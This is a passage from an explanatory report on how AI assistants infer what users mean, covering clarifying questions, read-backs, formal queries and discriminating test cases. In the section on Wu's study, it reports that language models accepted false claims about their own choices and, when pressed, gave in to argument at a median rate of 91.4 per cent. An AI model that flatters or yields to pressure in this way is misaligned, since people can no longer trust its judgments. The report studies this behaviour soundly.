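She also probably didn't choose the word for its precision. Ferreira (2008), in *Ambiguity, Accessibility, and a Division of Labor for Communicative Success*, describes evidence that speakers rarely avoid ambiguous sentences and seem to pick whatever is easiest to say. Listeners don't reliably notice when they have misunderstood. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intent more with Spanish than with a Chinese language, because the familiar sounds made them more confident.

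Some details are missing from a request because the person has no preference yet. A manager who has never thought about whether a late lunch counts as "afternoon" can't record an answer. The evidence for this in people comes mainly from studies of how questions shape answers. In the experiment with social security numbers, for example, participants probably had no firm price in mind beforehand.

Research on AI assistants has tended to assume how questions affect what people want instead of measuring it. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a relevant question can make a simulated user reconsider what it wants, with a probability between 10 and 80 per cent depending on its assigned personality. The researchers chose these probabilities, so they don't show how often real people reconsider. A record of what a person meant should still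 allow the entry "undecided", because the assistant may otherwise mistake silence for indifference.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the manager has left no record. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to her wanting the client call moved and 0.2 to her wanting it cancelled. A wrong action would cause her 50 units of trouble, and being interrupted by a question would cause her 2. All these numbers are invented.

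| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the call without asking | 0.2 × 50 | 10 |
| Asks, and her answer is always right | 2 | 2 |
| Asks, and her answer is right 90% of the time | 2 + 0.1 × 50 | 7 |

Her answer might be wrong because she glanced at the question on her phone between meetings, but the assistant should still follow it. If she answers "cancel", the probability that she wants the call cancelled rises from 0.2 to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

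To find the break-even point, let *p* be the probability of the likelier reading, *L* the cost of a wrong action and *c* the cost of a question. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking costs *c* if the answer is reliable. The assistant should therefore ask if:

- (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c* ÷ *L*

Here 1 − 2 ÷ 50 = 0.96, so the model should ask unless it is at least 96 per cent sure of its reading. If her answers are right only with probability *r*, the expected loss from asking is *c* + (1 − *r*)*L*, and the model should ask only when *p* < *r* − *c* ÷ *L*. With *r* = 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.86. When *p* is 0.8, a question is worth asking only if her answer has more than an 84 per cent chance of being right.

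M R and colleagues give a general formula for the value of a question. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *q* a question, *o* the person's answer, *y* a possible result and *U*(*y*) how much she values that result. E stands for an average over what the assistant doesn't know. Then:

- *V*(*q* | *h*) = E_*o*[max_*y* E(*U*(*y*) | *h*, *q*, *o*)] − max_*y* E(*U*(*y*) | *h*)

The first term is the best the assistant can expect to do once it has the answer, and the second is the best it can expect to do now. For the client call, a reliable answer raises the expected value from −10 to 0, so the question is worth 10. Asking subtracts 2, which leaves a gain of 8. If the answer is right only 90 per cent of the time, the question is worth 5 and the gain is 3.

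The two "max" terms mean that the assistant may choose any action, including one that doesn't fit the likelier reading. This matters when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that cancelling a call she wanted moved still has a loss of 50, but moving a call she wanted cancelled has a loss of only 5, because she can cancel the new appointment. If "move" has a probability of 0.8, moving the call has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1. Asking has a loss of 2, so it isn't worthwhile. If "cancel" has a probability of 0.8 instead, the expected loss is 10 for cancelling, 4 for moving and 2 for asking, so asking is best.

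The value of a question also depends on the purpose of the request. In an example from M R and colleagues, someone wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

The calculation is unreliable when its inputs are wrong. An assistant that puts a 97 per cent probability on "clear" meaning "cancel" will not ask, so if a manager uses the word differently, it will cancel her client call. A record protects her better because it doesn't depend on the assistant's uncertainty.

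### Whether models ask and whether the answers help

Sikes and Sreedharan tested four open models on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or directing a planetary rover. In each puzzle, a person has several goals but has told the robot only some of them. The researchers gave each model the stated goals and the plan the person expected the robot to follow, then asked it to name all the person's goals. None of the models asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence about ordinary conversations because the prompts asked for the goals outright.

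Commercial models seem to have improved in this respect. When Potts and Sudhof reran old ChatGPT requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking for clarification it needed less often than the original models had, though that signal was noisy.

Sikes and Sreedharan then told three of the models to ask questions, which were answered by another model that knew the person's true goals. Mistral asked an average of six questions per puzzle, Qwen four and Gemma two. With the same wording in the final prompt, Gemma named exactly the right goals in 42 per cent of the block-stacking puzzles, up from 13 per cent. On the rover puzzles, Qwen's share of exactly right answers fell from 52 to 37 per cent.

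The answers led the models to over-interpret more often. The share of Qwen's responses that added goals the person didn't have rose from 11 per cent without questions to 36 per cent with them. Gemma's rose from 17 to 33 per cent. In the manager's case, a model might ask about the client call and then wrongly conclude from her answer that she also wanted the following Friday cleared.

### Training a model to ask within a limit

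M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions about pictures. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and had a model write a short request from the rest. Qwen3-8B could then question a simulated user that had the full description but answered only what it was asked. They rewarded Qwen3-8B according to the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description, so nobody had to judge the questions themselves.

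Training improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7 per cent of the details before training and 78.2 per cent after. Without questions, it recovered 14.8 per cent before training and 13.6 per cent after.

The model was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When the researchers allowed it up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details and let it choose when to stop, it asked too few and recovered fewer details. They also trained a version on simulated users who might stop answering at any moment. They expected this version to learn to ask its most valuable questions first, but with impatient users it recovered 65.9 per cent of the details, while the version trained on patient users recovered 69.1 per cent.

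The researchers then tested the assistant on 76 people. Each person described six pictures for an image generator, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, and could stop answering questions at any point.

| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
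| Gain in similarity to the original picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row shows how much closer the generated picture came to the original than a picture made from the person's first request. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, on which identical pictures score 1, so both gains were small. People got better results with fewer questions and in less time, but they read and wrote more, so the number of questions is a poor measure of the burden on the user.

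The participants could look at the original picture throughout, and their first requests had a median length of 74 words. Good questions still drew out details they had missed. This is the most direct evidence here that a first statement to an AI assistant is incomplete. However, the study didn't test whether the assistant could tell when to ask, because it always asked until the person stopped it or it reached 15 questions. The study also didn't measure whether people were happier with the result.

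### Faulty requests and changing intent

A request can be misleading as well as incomplete. Zhang and colleagues use a taxonomy that sorts the ways a request can differ from what the person meant into four families. The examples below are invented.

| Fault | What goes wrong | What the manager might write |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The request obscures the goal | "Fridays are getting silly, aren't they?" |
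| Premise | It rests on a false assumption | "Move the client call to my free hour on Monday" (she has none) |
| Parameter | It lacks a detail the task needs | "Clear my afternoon" (she doesn't give the day) |
| Expression | Its wording is vague or ambiguous | "Clear my Friday afternoon" |

Each fault needs a different response. Asking whether she meant "move" or "cancel" resolves the ambiguous wording but not the false premise. If the assistant asks, "Which free hour on Monday?", it accepts her mistake and adds to the confusion. It should check the calendar first, tell her that Monday is full and ask what she would like instead.

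Zhang and colleagues put such faults into tasks on a simulated shopping site and in customer service for a shop and an airline. The standard simulated user had 10 units of patience. A question used up 2 and a rejected proposal 4, so the agent couldn't simply ask about everything. The user could also change its mind without announcing it, and later answers would then reflect the new intent. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model, the average scores out of 100 were:

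| Task | Never asks | Plain asking | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping site | 52.5 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Shop customer service | 49.9 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| Airline customer service | 46.6 | 55.3 | 59.5 |

Asking helped most in customer service, where the agent changes orders and bookings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mistakes about intent do more damage there, which fits the break-even formula, though the tasks also differ in other ways. On the shopping site, however, one questioning method scored 45.6, lower than an agent that never asked.

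Many of the questions were also poorly aimed. On the shopping site, fewer than half of each method's questions asked about a requirement the user had not yet revealed. With plain asking, about three-fifths of the score came from tasks in which the agent had not found out everything the user wanted. It guessed the rest and happened to earn credit, so its score overstates how well it tracked the user's intent.

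Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial AI agent to see whether real requests have such faults. They report that the request did not align with the user's intent in 23.7 per cent of the sessions, counting only cases on which two judges strictly agreed. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower scores. But the judges compared the requests with intents that the platform had extracted, not with records the users had made in advance, so the figure has the same weakness as other labels produced after the fact.

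Models can also lose track of changes that users announce. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned single questions with known answers into conversations. In the main test, the user revealed details twice, revised details twice and switched tasks twice, always ending with the original question. GPT-5.5's score on school maths problems fell from 99.0 per cent to 80.5. Switching tasks lowered the score most. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5 per cent with two switches alone, compared with 97.0 for two revisions and 96.0 for two additions. The drop varied a good deal between tasks and models. On software repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 86 to 84 per cent.

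Part of the problem is knowing what the user currently wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's intent after each turn, it was right 96 per cent of the time after two revisions and 82 per cent after two task switches. They also repeated the correct, up-to-date intent to GPT-5.5 at every turn while it wrote database queries. In conversations with task switches, this raised its score from 65 to 75 per cent, still short of the 80 per cent it scored when it got the whole request in one message.

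An updated record helps, but the old conversation may still interfere. For a large change, the manager could give the assistant the current record in a new conversation. Tack and colleagues didn't test this as a remedy, but it is close to their single-message condition.

### Questions that don't help

An assistant can ask too many questions. If the burden of answering each one is 2, six questions about Friday add up to 12, more than the 10 the manager would risk if the assistant moved the call without asking. People also stop answering: in the picture study, they answered a median of three questions before asking for the result, so an assistant that starts with the colour of the calendar entry may never reach the client call. It should ask the most valuable question first and stop when the next one is worth less than the burden of answering it.

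A leading question can be worse than no question. Suppose the assistant asks, "You'd like me to move the client call, right?", and she says yes without thinking, when she would also have said yes to "cancel". Her answer carries no information, so the expected loss is 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 12, compared with 10 for acting at once. The assistant may then treat her yes as confirmation, which is also a problem when it restates a request. Asking "Should I move the client call or cancel it?" makes her choose. An open question also lets her mention an option the assistant had missed. After training, the assistant in the picture study asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and people's answers contained less hedging and speculation.

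Sometimes the person can't answer the question. In one of Sikes and Sreedharan's rover puzzles, a model noted that the plan included calibrating for "objective 1" and asked whether the person wanted the robot to photograph it and send back the picture. Someone who just wanted a photograph of a rock might not know. The manager would have the same trouble if the assistant asked whether to "decline the event instance or the series". It should ask whether she wants to miss the meeting once or every week. If she can't answer because she has no preference yet, a concrete option, such as a lunch that ends at 1.30, may help her form one.

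Tests with simulated users miss many of these difficulties. In the picture experiments, the simulated user had the complete description. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a program kept track of exactly what the user wanted at each moment, and Tack and colleagues scripted every change in advance. Real people forget, guess, and sometimes find out what they want while answering. Even the 76 human participants had an unusually clear intent, because it was shown on their screens.

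A simulated user can also be too helpful or wrong. The model that answered questions in Sikes and Sreedharan's study often listed every goal, which left the questioner nothing to infer. At other times it gave false information, such as saying that the list of goals in the robot's file was complete. The results therefore depend on the quality of the answers as well as the questions.

A more realistic test would recruit people with their own requests and ask them to write down the purpose, the limits and what result would be unacceptable before the assistant replies. Half could then answer the assistant's questions before getting a result, while the other half got one straight away. The researchers would compare each result with the person's record, and ask those whose record had changed whether a question had corrected a misreading or changed their minds.

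## Repeating the interpretation back for confirmation

The assistant can tell the manager what it thinks she wants instead of asking her: "I'll cancel your one-to-one and your client call on Friday. Is that right?" This is a *read-back*, a restatement of the inferred intent for her to confirm or correct. She can answer with little effort, and a "no" before any email goes out prevents the mistake. A "yes" is useful only if she would have said "no" to a wrong restatement.

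### How pilots and patients do it

When an air traffic controller gives a pilot an instruction, such as a new altitude, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes. The controller, who knows what the instruction should have been, is in the manager's position, and the pilot is in the assistant's.

US government researchers have counted how often this goes wrong in recordings of radio traffic. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers flights between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers arrivals and departures. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers flights between airports again, using recordings from June 2016.

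| Study | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs the controller didn't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports, 1993 | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Arrivals and departures, 1996 | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Between airports, 2017 | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Read-back errors were rare, but controllers missed many of them. The first and last percentages are rough because they rest on few errors. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, report that controllers corrected an average of 66 per cent of errors across all settings, 89 per cent between airports and 50 per cent on the ground. They think expectation is a basic cause of the misses. More than 99 per cent of read-backs are correct, so controllers expect a correct one and hear what they expect. If the same is true of AI assistants, people will check restatements less carefully as the assistants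 become more accurate.

The 1998 study also analysed 386 reports of incidents, mostly from pilots. In one, a controller told a pilot to turn to a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller accepted this read-back, which could describe a change of either heading or altitude, and thought the pilot was turning from 310 to 270 degrees. The pilot was descending from 31,000 to 27,000 feet, and came closer to another aircraft than the rules allow.

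In another incident, a controller gave a heading of 200 when he meant 050, and did not notice when the pilot repeated the wrong number. Speakers failing to catch their own mistakes made up 18 per cent of the errors in these reports. This doesn't show how common such failures are, because people mostly report errors that had consequences. The manager could make the same kind of mistake by typing "Friday" when she meant Thursday. A restatement that mentioned Friday would look right to her because it matched what she had typed.

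Doctors and nurses use a related method called *teach-back*, in which patients explain their instructions in their own words and the clinician corrects any mistakes. *Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites studies in which up to 78 per cent of emergency patients did not fully understand their discharge instructions. In *Teach-back*, a systematic review, 95 per cent of the studies reported that the method was effective, but the studies were of moderate quality and most measured what patients had learned immediately afterwards. Not all the evidence comes from randomised trials. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020), for example, compared a teach-back group with one that had a standard discharge, so other differences between the groups could have affected the comparison.

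The method also has a drawback. According to *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions*, seven studies found that patients understood and remembered more after teach-back but were less satisfied. In one, patients found it "condescending".

These results are weaker evidence for read-backs than they look. Explaining instructions aloud probably helps patients remember them even if the clinician corrects nothing, and a language model doesn't need that practice. The relevant measure for read-backs is how many misunderstandings the clinician catches. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* reports that physicians corrected misunderstandings on the spot, but leaves the question of how much they corrected to future work.

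### What changes when a model does the repeating

Aviation instructions use standard phrases, so the main danger is that the pilot mishears or forgets something. The instruction itself determines the correct read-back, so software can check it. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) describes software for detecting errors that controllers have missed.

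The manager's assistant received every word of her request correctly, so replying "You'd like me to clear your Friday afternoon" would be a perfect read-back by aviation standards, but it wouldn't show her how the assistant had interpreted the request. It has to restate the request in different words, as patients do in teach-back. A doctor can reasonably expect a patient who explains something well to act on it. But a model may explain a request correctly and then do something else, so someone still has to compare the result with the restatement the manager approved.

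Cardosi and colleagues advise air traffic controllers to check each read-back against their written notes on the flight instead of relying on what they expect to hear. This practice carries over well to the manager, who can check the restatement against her own notes if she wrote down what she wanted beforehand.

### People who accept the opposite of what they chose

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between faces and then secretly swapped their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they gave detailed and confident reasons for choices they hadn't made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

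Wu tested whether it also affects people who rate AI answers, whose judgments developers use to train models. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better answer in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

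The reasons people gave are also informative:

| What the participant wrote | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that it was the wrong answer | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fitted only the answer they had really chosen | 69 |
| Gave reasons that fitted only the swapped answer | 42 |
| Gave reasons too vague to tell | 71 |

In about a third of cases, people didn't object to the swap, but their explanation still reflected their original choice. A "yes" button would not have recorded this. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed and said nothing. AI models did most of the work of classifying the responses, given both answers, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

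The experiment shows that people can fail to object to a plain misstatement of what they chose seconds earlier. We can't infer from it how often the manager would approve a wrong restatement. Participants were told what they had chosen and asked why, whereas people given a read-back are asked whether it is right, which probably leads more of them to object. The participants were also judging unfamiliar text that had no effect on their lives.

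Wu then ran a similar test on 15 language models, since developers often use models in place of human raters. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly and falsely told it that it had preferred the other answer, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1 to 33 per cent of the time.

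Some of the models seem to have caught the false claim by referring to the reasons they had given earlier. When Wu had them first state only their choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models detected nearly all the false claims either way, and one showed the opposite pattern.

Wu also correctly told the models what they had chosen, but added that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. Testing read-backs on simulated users could therefore mislead a developer in both directions, because the simulated users may catch calmly stated mistakes that people would miss, and may give in to an assistant that argues for its own reading. The models Wu tested, such as GPT-4o-mini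 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

### Does it help to care about the answer?

The manager cares much more about her client than Wu's participants cared about Lucifer, so she may be more likely to notice a mistake. Some evidence supports this. Wu cites a study of moral attitudes in which people detected 33 to 50 per cent of the reversals, compared with 13 per cent for faces. The 15 models also tended to accept false claims more often when their preference was weak. But Wu measured the strength of a model's preference indirectly, counting it as strong if it matched the human raters' choice, and did not report a comparable test on the human participants.

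Evidence from air traffic control is mixed. In the 1996 recordings, controllers caught 11 of 14 wrong altitudes but only 13 of 29 wrong headings. Wrong altitudes are particularly dangerous, so controllers may listen for them more carefully. Cardosi and colleagues suggest instead that controllers assign the same altitudes routinely and so recognise a wrong one more easily.

High stakes don't guarantee that people will notice a mistake when an interpretation is repeated back to them. Air traffic controllers are responsible for people's lives, and one reported losing his certification after missing a single wrong read-back in a busy period. Even for moral attitudes, people missed at least half of the reversals. The manager is more likely to object to "cancel the client call" than to a new time of 8 am on Monday, which she may not think about until Sunday evening.

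### How much a "yes" is worth

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's reading is right before the manager answers. Let *a* be the share of right restatements she accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones she accepts. If she says "yes", the probability that the reading is right becomes:

- *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose *p* is 0.8, *a* is 0.98 and *f* is 0.6. These figures are invented. In 1,000 requests, the assistant is right 800 times, and she accepts 784 of those restatements. It is wrong 200 times, and she accepts 120 of those. So 784 of her 904 acceptances are correct, or 87 per cent. The result depends heavily on *f*:

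| Share of wrong restatements she accepts | Probability that the reading is right after a "yes" |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.87 |
| 40% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.975 |

In the first row, she accepts right and wrong restatements equally often, so the assistant learns nothing from her "yes". The 40 per cent in the third row is the share of wrong read-backs that controllers didn't correct in the 1996 recordings.

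When a wrong action meant a loss of 50 for the manager and a question meant a loss of 2, the assistant needed to be 96 per cent sure before acting without asking. If it is 80 per cent sure before it restates her request, her "yes" raises that to 96 per cent only if she accepts no more than about 16 per cent of wrong restatements. Showing her the same text again adds little, because whatever made her miss the mistake the first time will probably make her miss it again.

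A "no" is much stronger evidence. Even if she accepts 60 per cent of wrong restatements, she rejects 80 of the 200 wrong ones and only 16 of the 800 right ones. A "no" therefore raises the probability of a misreading from 20 to 83 per cent, though it doesn't reveal what she meant.

### Wording a restatement so that she can reject it

To lower *f*, the assistant should word a restatement like a stated assumption, so that it would be false on the other readings.

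| Restatement | Move the meetings | Cancel the meetings | Accept no new meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll free up your Friday afternoon." | Fits | Fits | Fits, if she takes it to mean the hours between meetings |
| "I'll take both meetings out of Friday afternoon." | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| "I'll cancel the 1 pm one-to-one and the 2.30 client call, and I won't rebook them." | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |

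The second sentence sounds specific because it mentions the meetings, but it leaves unclear whether they would be moved or cancelled. If she wants them moved, only the third sentence gives her something to reject.

Cardosi and colleagues apply the same principle when they advise pilots to make clear what a number refers to. "Roger 250" could refer to a heading, an altitude or a speed, but "climbing to 250" can only refer to an altitude. They also advise controllers to stress anything that differs from what the pilot expects, for example by repeating the runway number when it has changed. Similarly, if the assistant has always moved the manager's meetings before, it could write, "This time I'll cancel them, not move them."

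Restatements should also be short. In the 1993 recordings, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4 per cent of all instructions but led to 26 per cent of the wrong read-backs. This supports brevity only indirectly, because pilots had to remember what they heard, while the manager can reread a text. But a long restatement also gives her more to check, and she may overlook the detail she needs, such as what will happen to the client call, in a list that includes the colour of the calendar entry.

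When the manager corrects something, the assistant should restate the whole plan. Cardosi describes a pilot who got a speed and an air-pressure setting wrong in one read-back. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which came last, and missed the speed. Similarly, the manager might correct the time of the one-to-one and overlook the cancelled client call in the same sentence.

### Approving, choosing or putting it in her own words

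A single text with a "yes" button takes the manager the least effort, but she can approve it without reading it, just as she can with approval prompts during a task. She may also find the wording convincing just because it is fluent.

A choice between "Move the client call" and "Cancel the client call" shows the user that there is something to decide, but it can do harm if she answers without reading it. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant's reading is right 80 per cent of the time, and that she answers 60 per cent of questions without reading them and the rest perfectly. With a "yes" button, her careless answers leave the assistant's reading in place and her careful ones correct any mistake, so the assistant ends up with the right reading 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88 per cent of the time. With two buttons in random order, her careless answers are right only half the time, and the total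 falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 per cent, which is lower than the 80 per cent the assistant would get without asking.

On these numbers, the two buttons do better than the "yes" button only if they reduce her careless answers from 60 per cent to below 24 per cent. They may well, because she can't answer "yes" by reflex, but a developer should measure this before relying on it. Always putting the assistant's guess first would avoid the random errors, but someone who always presses the first button would again be approving a single text.

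The third option is to ask her to say in her own words what she expects to happen, for example with "Where will your two Friday meetings be when I've finished?" The assistant then compares her answer with its plan. She can mention a reading it hadn't considered, such as a colleague taking the call, and she can't answer without thinking about the meetings. Wu's results give some indirect support, since people who had failed to object often gave explanations that reflected their real choice.

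The assistant should ask before it shows her its own version, because she might otherwise borrow its wording, as some of Wu's participants seem to have done. It also has to interpret her answer, and it could not tell from "out of the way" what she meant. Writing an answer takes longer than pressing a button, and some people will find the request as condescending as patients found teach-back. Asking for a written answer makes most sense when an action has serious consequences or is hard to undo. For a routine change, a specific restatement or a choice is probably enough, and a sample calendar may be easier to judge than either.

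### A formal query that reads like English

Ordinary sentences can be vague even when they sound precise. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* proposes that users instead confirm a *formal query*, which reads much like English but has an exact meaning that software can check. The researchers built a system called Astrogator for Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely.

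In the full design, a user describes a task and a language model turns the description into a formal query. The user confirms or rejects the query. A model then writes a program, and a verifier checks whether it does what the query requires. Finally, the user sees any assumptions the program makes about details the query left open, such as which account will own a new file.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks to copy a file from one location to another. The user might want a second copy on the remote computer, a copy sent there from the managing computer, or a copy sent from the remote computer to the managing one. The researchers meant the first, but all six models they tried wrote programs only for the second. In Astrogator's example queries for moving and copying files, each location has a label, as in "from remote /tmp to controller /backup", where "controller" means the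 managing computer. A version of the query language for calendars might allow "move", "cancel" and "decline" but not "free up".

The researchers recognise that users might approve a query that doesn't match their intent, and try to prevent this in two ways. First, they keep technical details out of the query. A user who wants the software package numpy sees "numpy", and a trusted database supplies the name a particular system requires, such as "python3-numpy". Second, they don't expect users to foresee everything a program might depend on. If a program needs other software to be installed already, the verifier can report that assumption afterwards in terms the user should be able to judge.

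In a test on 1,260 programs that six models had written for 21 tasks, the verifier accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83 per cent) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92 per cent). Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 49 were for a file-copying task. Many of these copied from the wrong computer, which would give the right result if that computer held a file with the same contents. The verifier lists this assumption in its output, so the user would have to notice and reject it.

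The researchers wrote the queries for this test by hand, so the results measure how well the verifier compares programs with queries, but not how well users compare queries with what they want. To measure that, researchers could give people tasks of their own, show them a mix of right and wrong queries, and count how many wrong ones they approve.

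## Testing the interpretation on cases where readings differ

A restatement can be as ambiguous as the request. If someone asks for a program that will "remove duplicates" from a list, and the assistant replies that it will remove the duplicates, she still doesn't know how it understood her. A concrete result is harder to misunderstand. Lahiri gives the example of the list [1,2,3,2,4], where the result should be [1,2,3,4] if she wants one copy of each number, or [1,3,4] if she wants only the numbers that never repeat. She can tell which list she wants even if she hadn't noticed that her words allow both.

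This list is a *discriminating case*, a concrete case on which two readings require different results. Not every list would do. The table adds two further readings and two further lists:

| Reading | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,2,4] | [3,1,3,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each number | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,4] | [3,1,2] |
| Keep the last copy of each number | [1,2,3] | [1,3,2,4] | [1,3,2] |
| Keep one copy and sort the list | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,4] | [1,2,3] |
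| Keep only numbers that appear once | [1,2,3] | [1,3,4] | [1,2] |

All four readings give the same result on the first list, because nothing in it repeats. Lahiri's list distinguishes most of them, but keeping the first copy and sorting still give the same result. On the third list, each reading gives a different result.

The method has four steps:

1. The model produces several candidate results, such as programs, that may reflect different readings.
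2. Software looks for an input on which the candidates disagree.
3. The person says which output is right.
4. The software discards the candidates that give any other output, and repeats the process with those that remain.

A manager might give an assistant a standing instruction to clear her calendar every Friday. If the first five Fridays have only internal meetings, the assistant can't tell whether she would want external ones moved or cancelled. It can invent a Friday with a client call and show her two finished calendars, one with the call moved to Tuesday and one with it cancelled. She can then settle the question before a real client is involved. She also needs a way to reject both calendars, since neither may match what she meant.

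### TiCoder

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool that applies this method to programming. The person describes what a program should do, and a language model writes several programs and tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and shows the person the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.

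Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the scoring rule. If *a* programs pass a test and *b* fail it, the score is the smaller number divided by the larger:

- score = min(*a*, *b*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*)

With ten programs, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, and either answer from the person removes half of them. A test that nine pass and one fails scores 0.11. A test that all ten pass scores 0, because the person's answer can't separate them.

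In one example, a person wants a program that checks whether a text contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder prompts her to say whether the program should accept "aa_bb_cc". If she says no, because she meant exactly two sequences, TiCoder drops every program that accepts it. If the program was never meant to handle the input, such as −4 for a square root program, she can answer "undefined", and TiCoder keeps all the programs.

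Fakhoury and colleagues tested this on 15 programmers. Each did three short tasks that required finding the correct program, if there was one, among suggestions from GPT-3.5. For one task, they saw all five suggestions. For another, they first judged whether two tests were right, and for the third, they supplied the expected outputs themselves. In both of those tasks, the tool removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

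| | No tests | Judged two tests | Supplied two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental effort (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 40 to 84 per cent was statistically significant, but the rise to 64 per cent and the differences in time were not. The reduction in effort was significant in both conditions.

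One task shows that supplying an answer can be harder than recognising one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. That mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip a test they are unsure about. They also note that some people might have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it.

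This is an early and favourable test. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 were academics. The researchers chose tests that would each catch one or two of the wrong programs, which a real tool can't guarantee. The participants also compared programs with a written task description rather than with something they wanted themselves, so the study is stronger evidence that discriminating cases help people judge code than that they help people express their own intent.

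In a larger trial, the researchers had a correct program answer the questions instead of people. Across four models and two sets of problems, the share of problems that the top-ranked program solved rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. Real users make mistakes, so they would probably gain less.

### Questions about behaviour

Some examples are tedious to judge. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) imagine Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. In the one example she gives, she is the only person smiling and the only blonde, so it also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling and another that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. A crowded photo might distinguish these programs, but she would have to label every face in it.

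Their tool, Socrates, describes a simpler, imaginary photo instead. In it, Alice is blonde, smiling and not on the far left. Person X is smiling and on the far left but not blonde, and Person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left. Socrates asks who should stay unblurred and offers the answers "only Alice", "Alice and Person X", "Alice and Person Y" and "none of the above". Each answer rules out a group of programs.

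Socrates looks for questions that are easy to understand and will remove many candidate programs whatever the person answers. If the answer that fits the most programs fits a share *m* of them, the question will remove at least 1 − *m*. A yes-or-no question is sure to remove at most half of the candidates. A question with four answers that each fit a quarter of the candidates will remove three-quarters, though its options take longer to read.

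Barnaby and colleagues compared Socrates with earlier methods on 157 tasks that involved tables, structured data and images. Socrates found the right program for every task. Two earlier methods found it in 78 and 76 per cent of the table and data tasks, and a third found it in 86 per cent of the image tasks. In a separate study, 18 computer science students answered Socrates's questions 38 per cent more accurately than questions that asked them to label examples.

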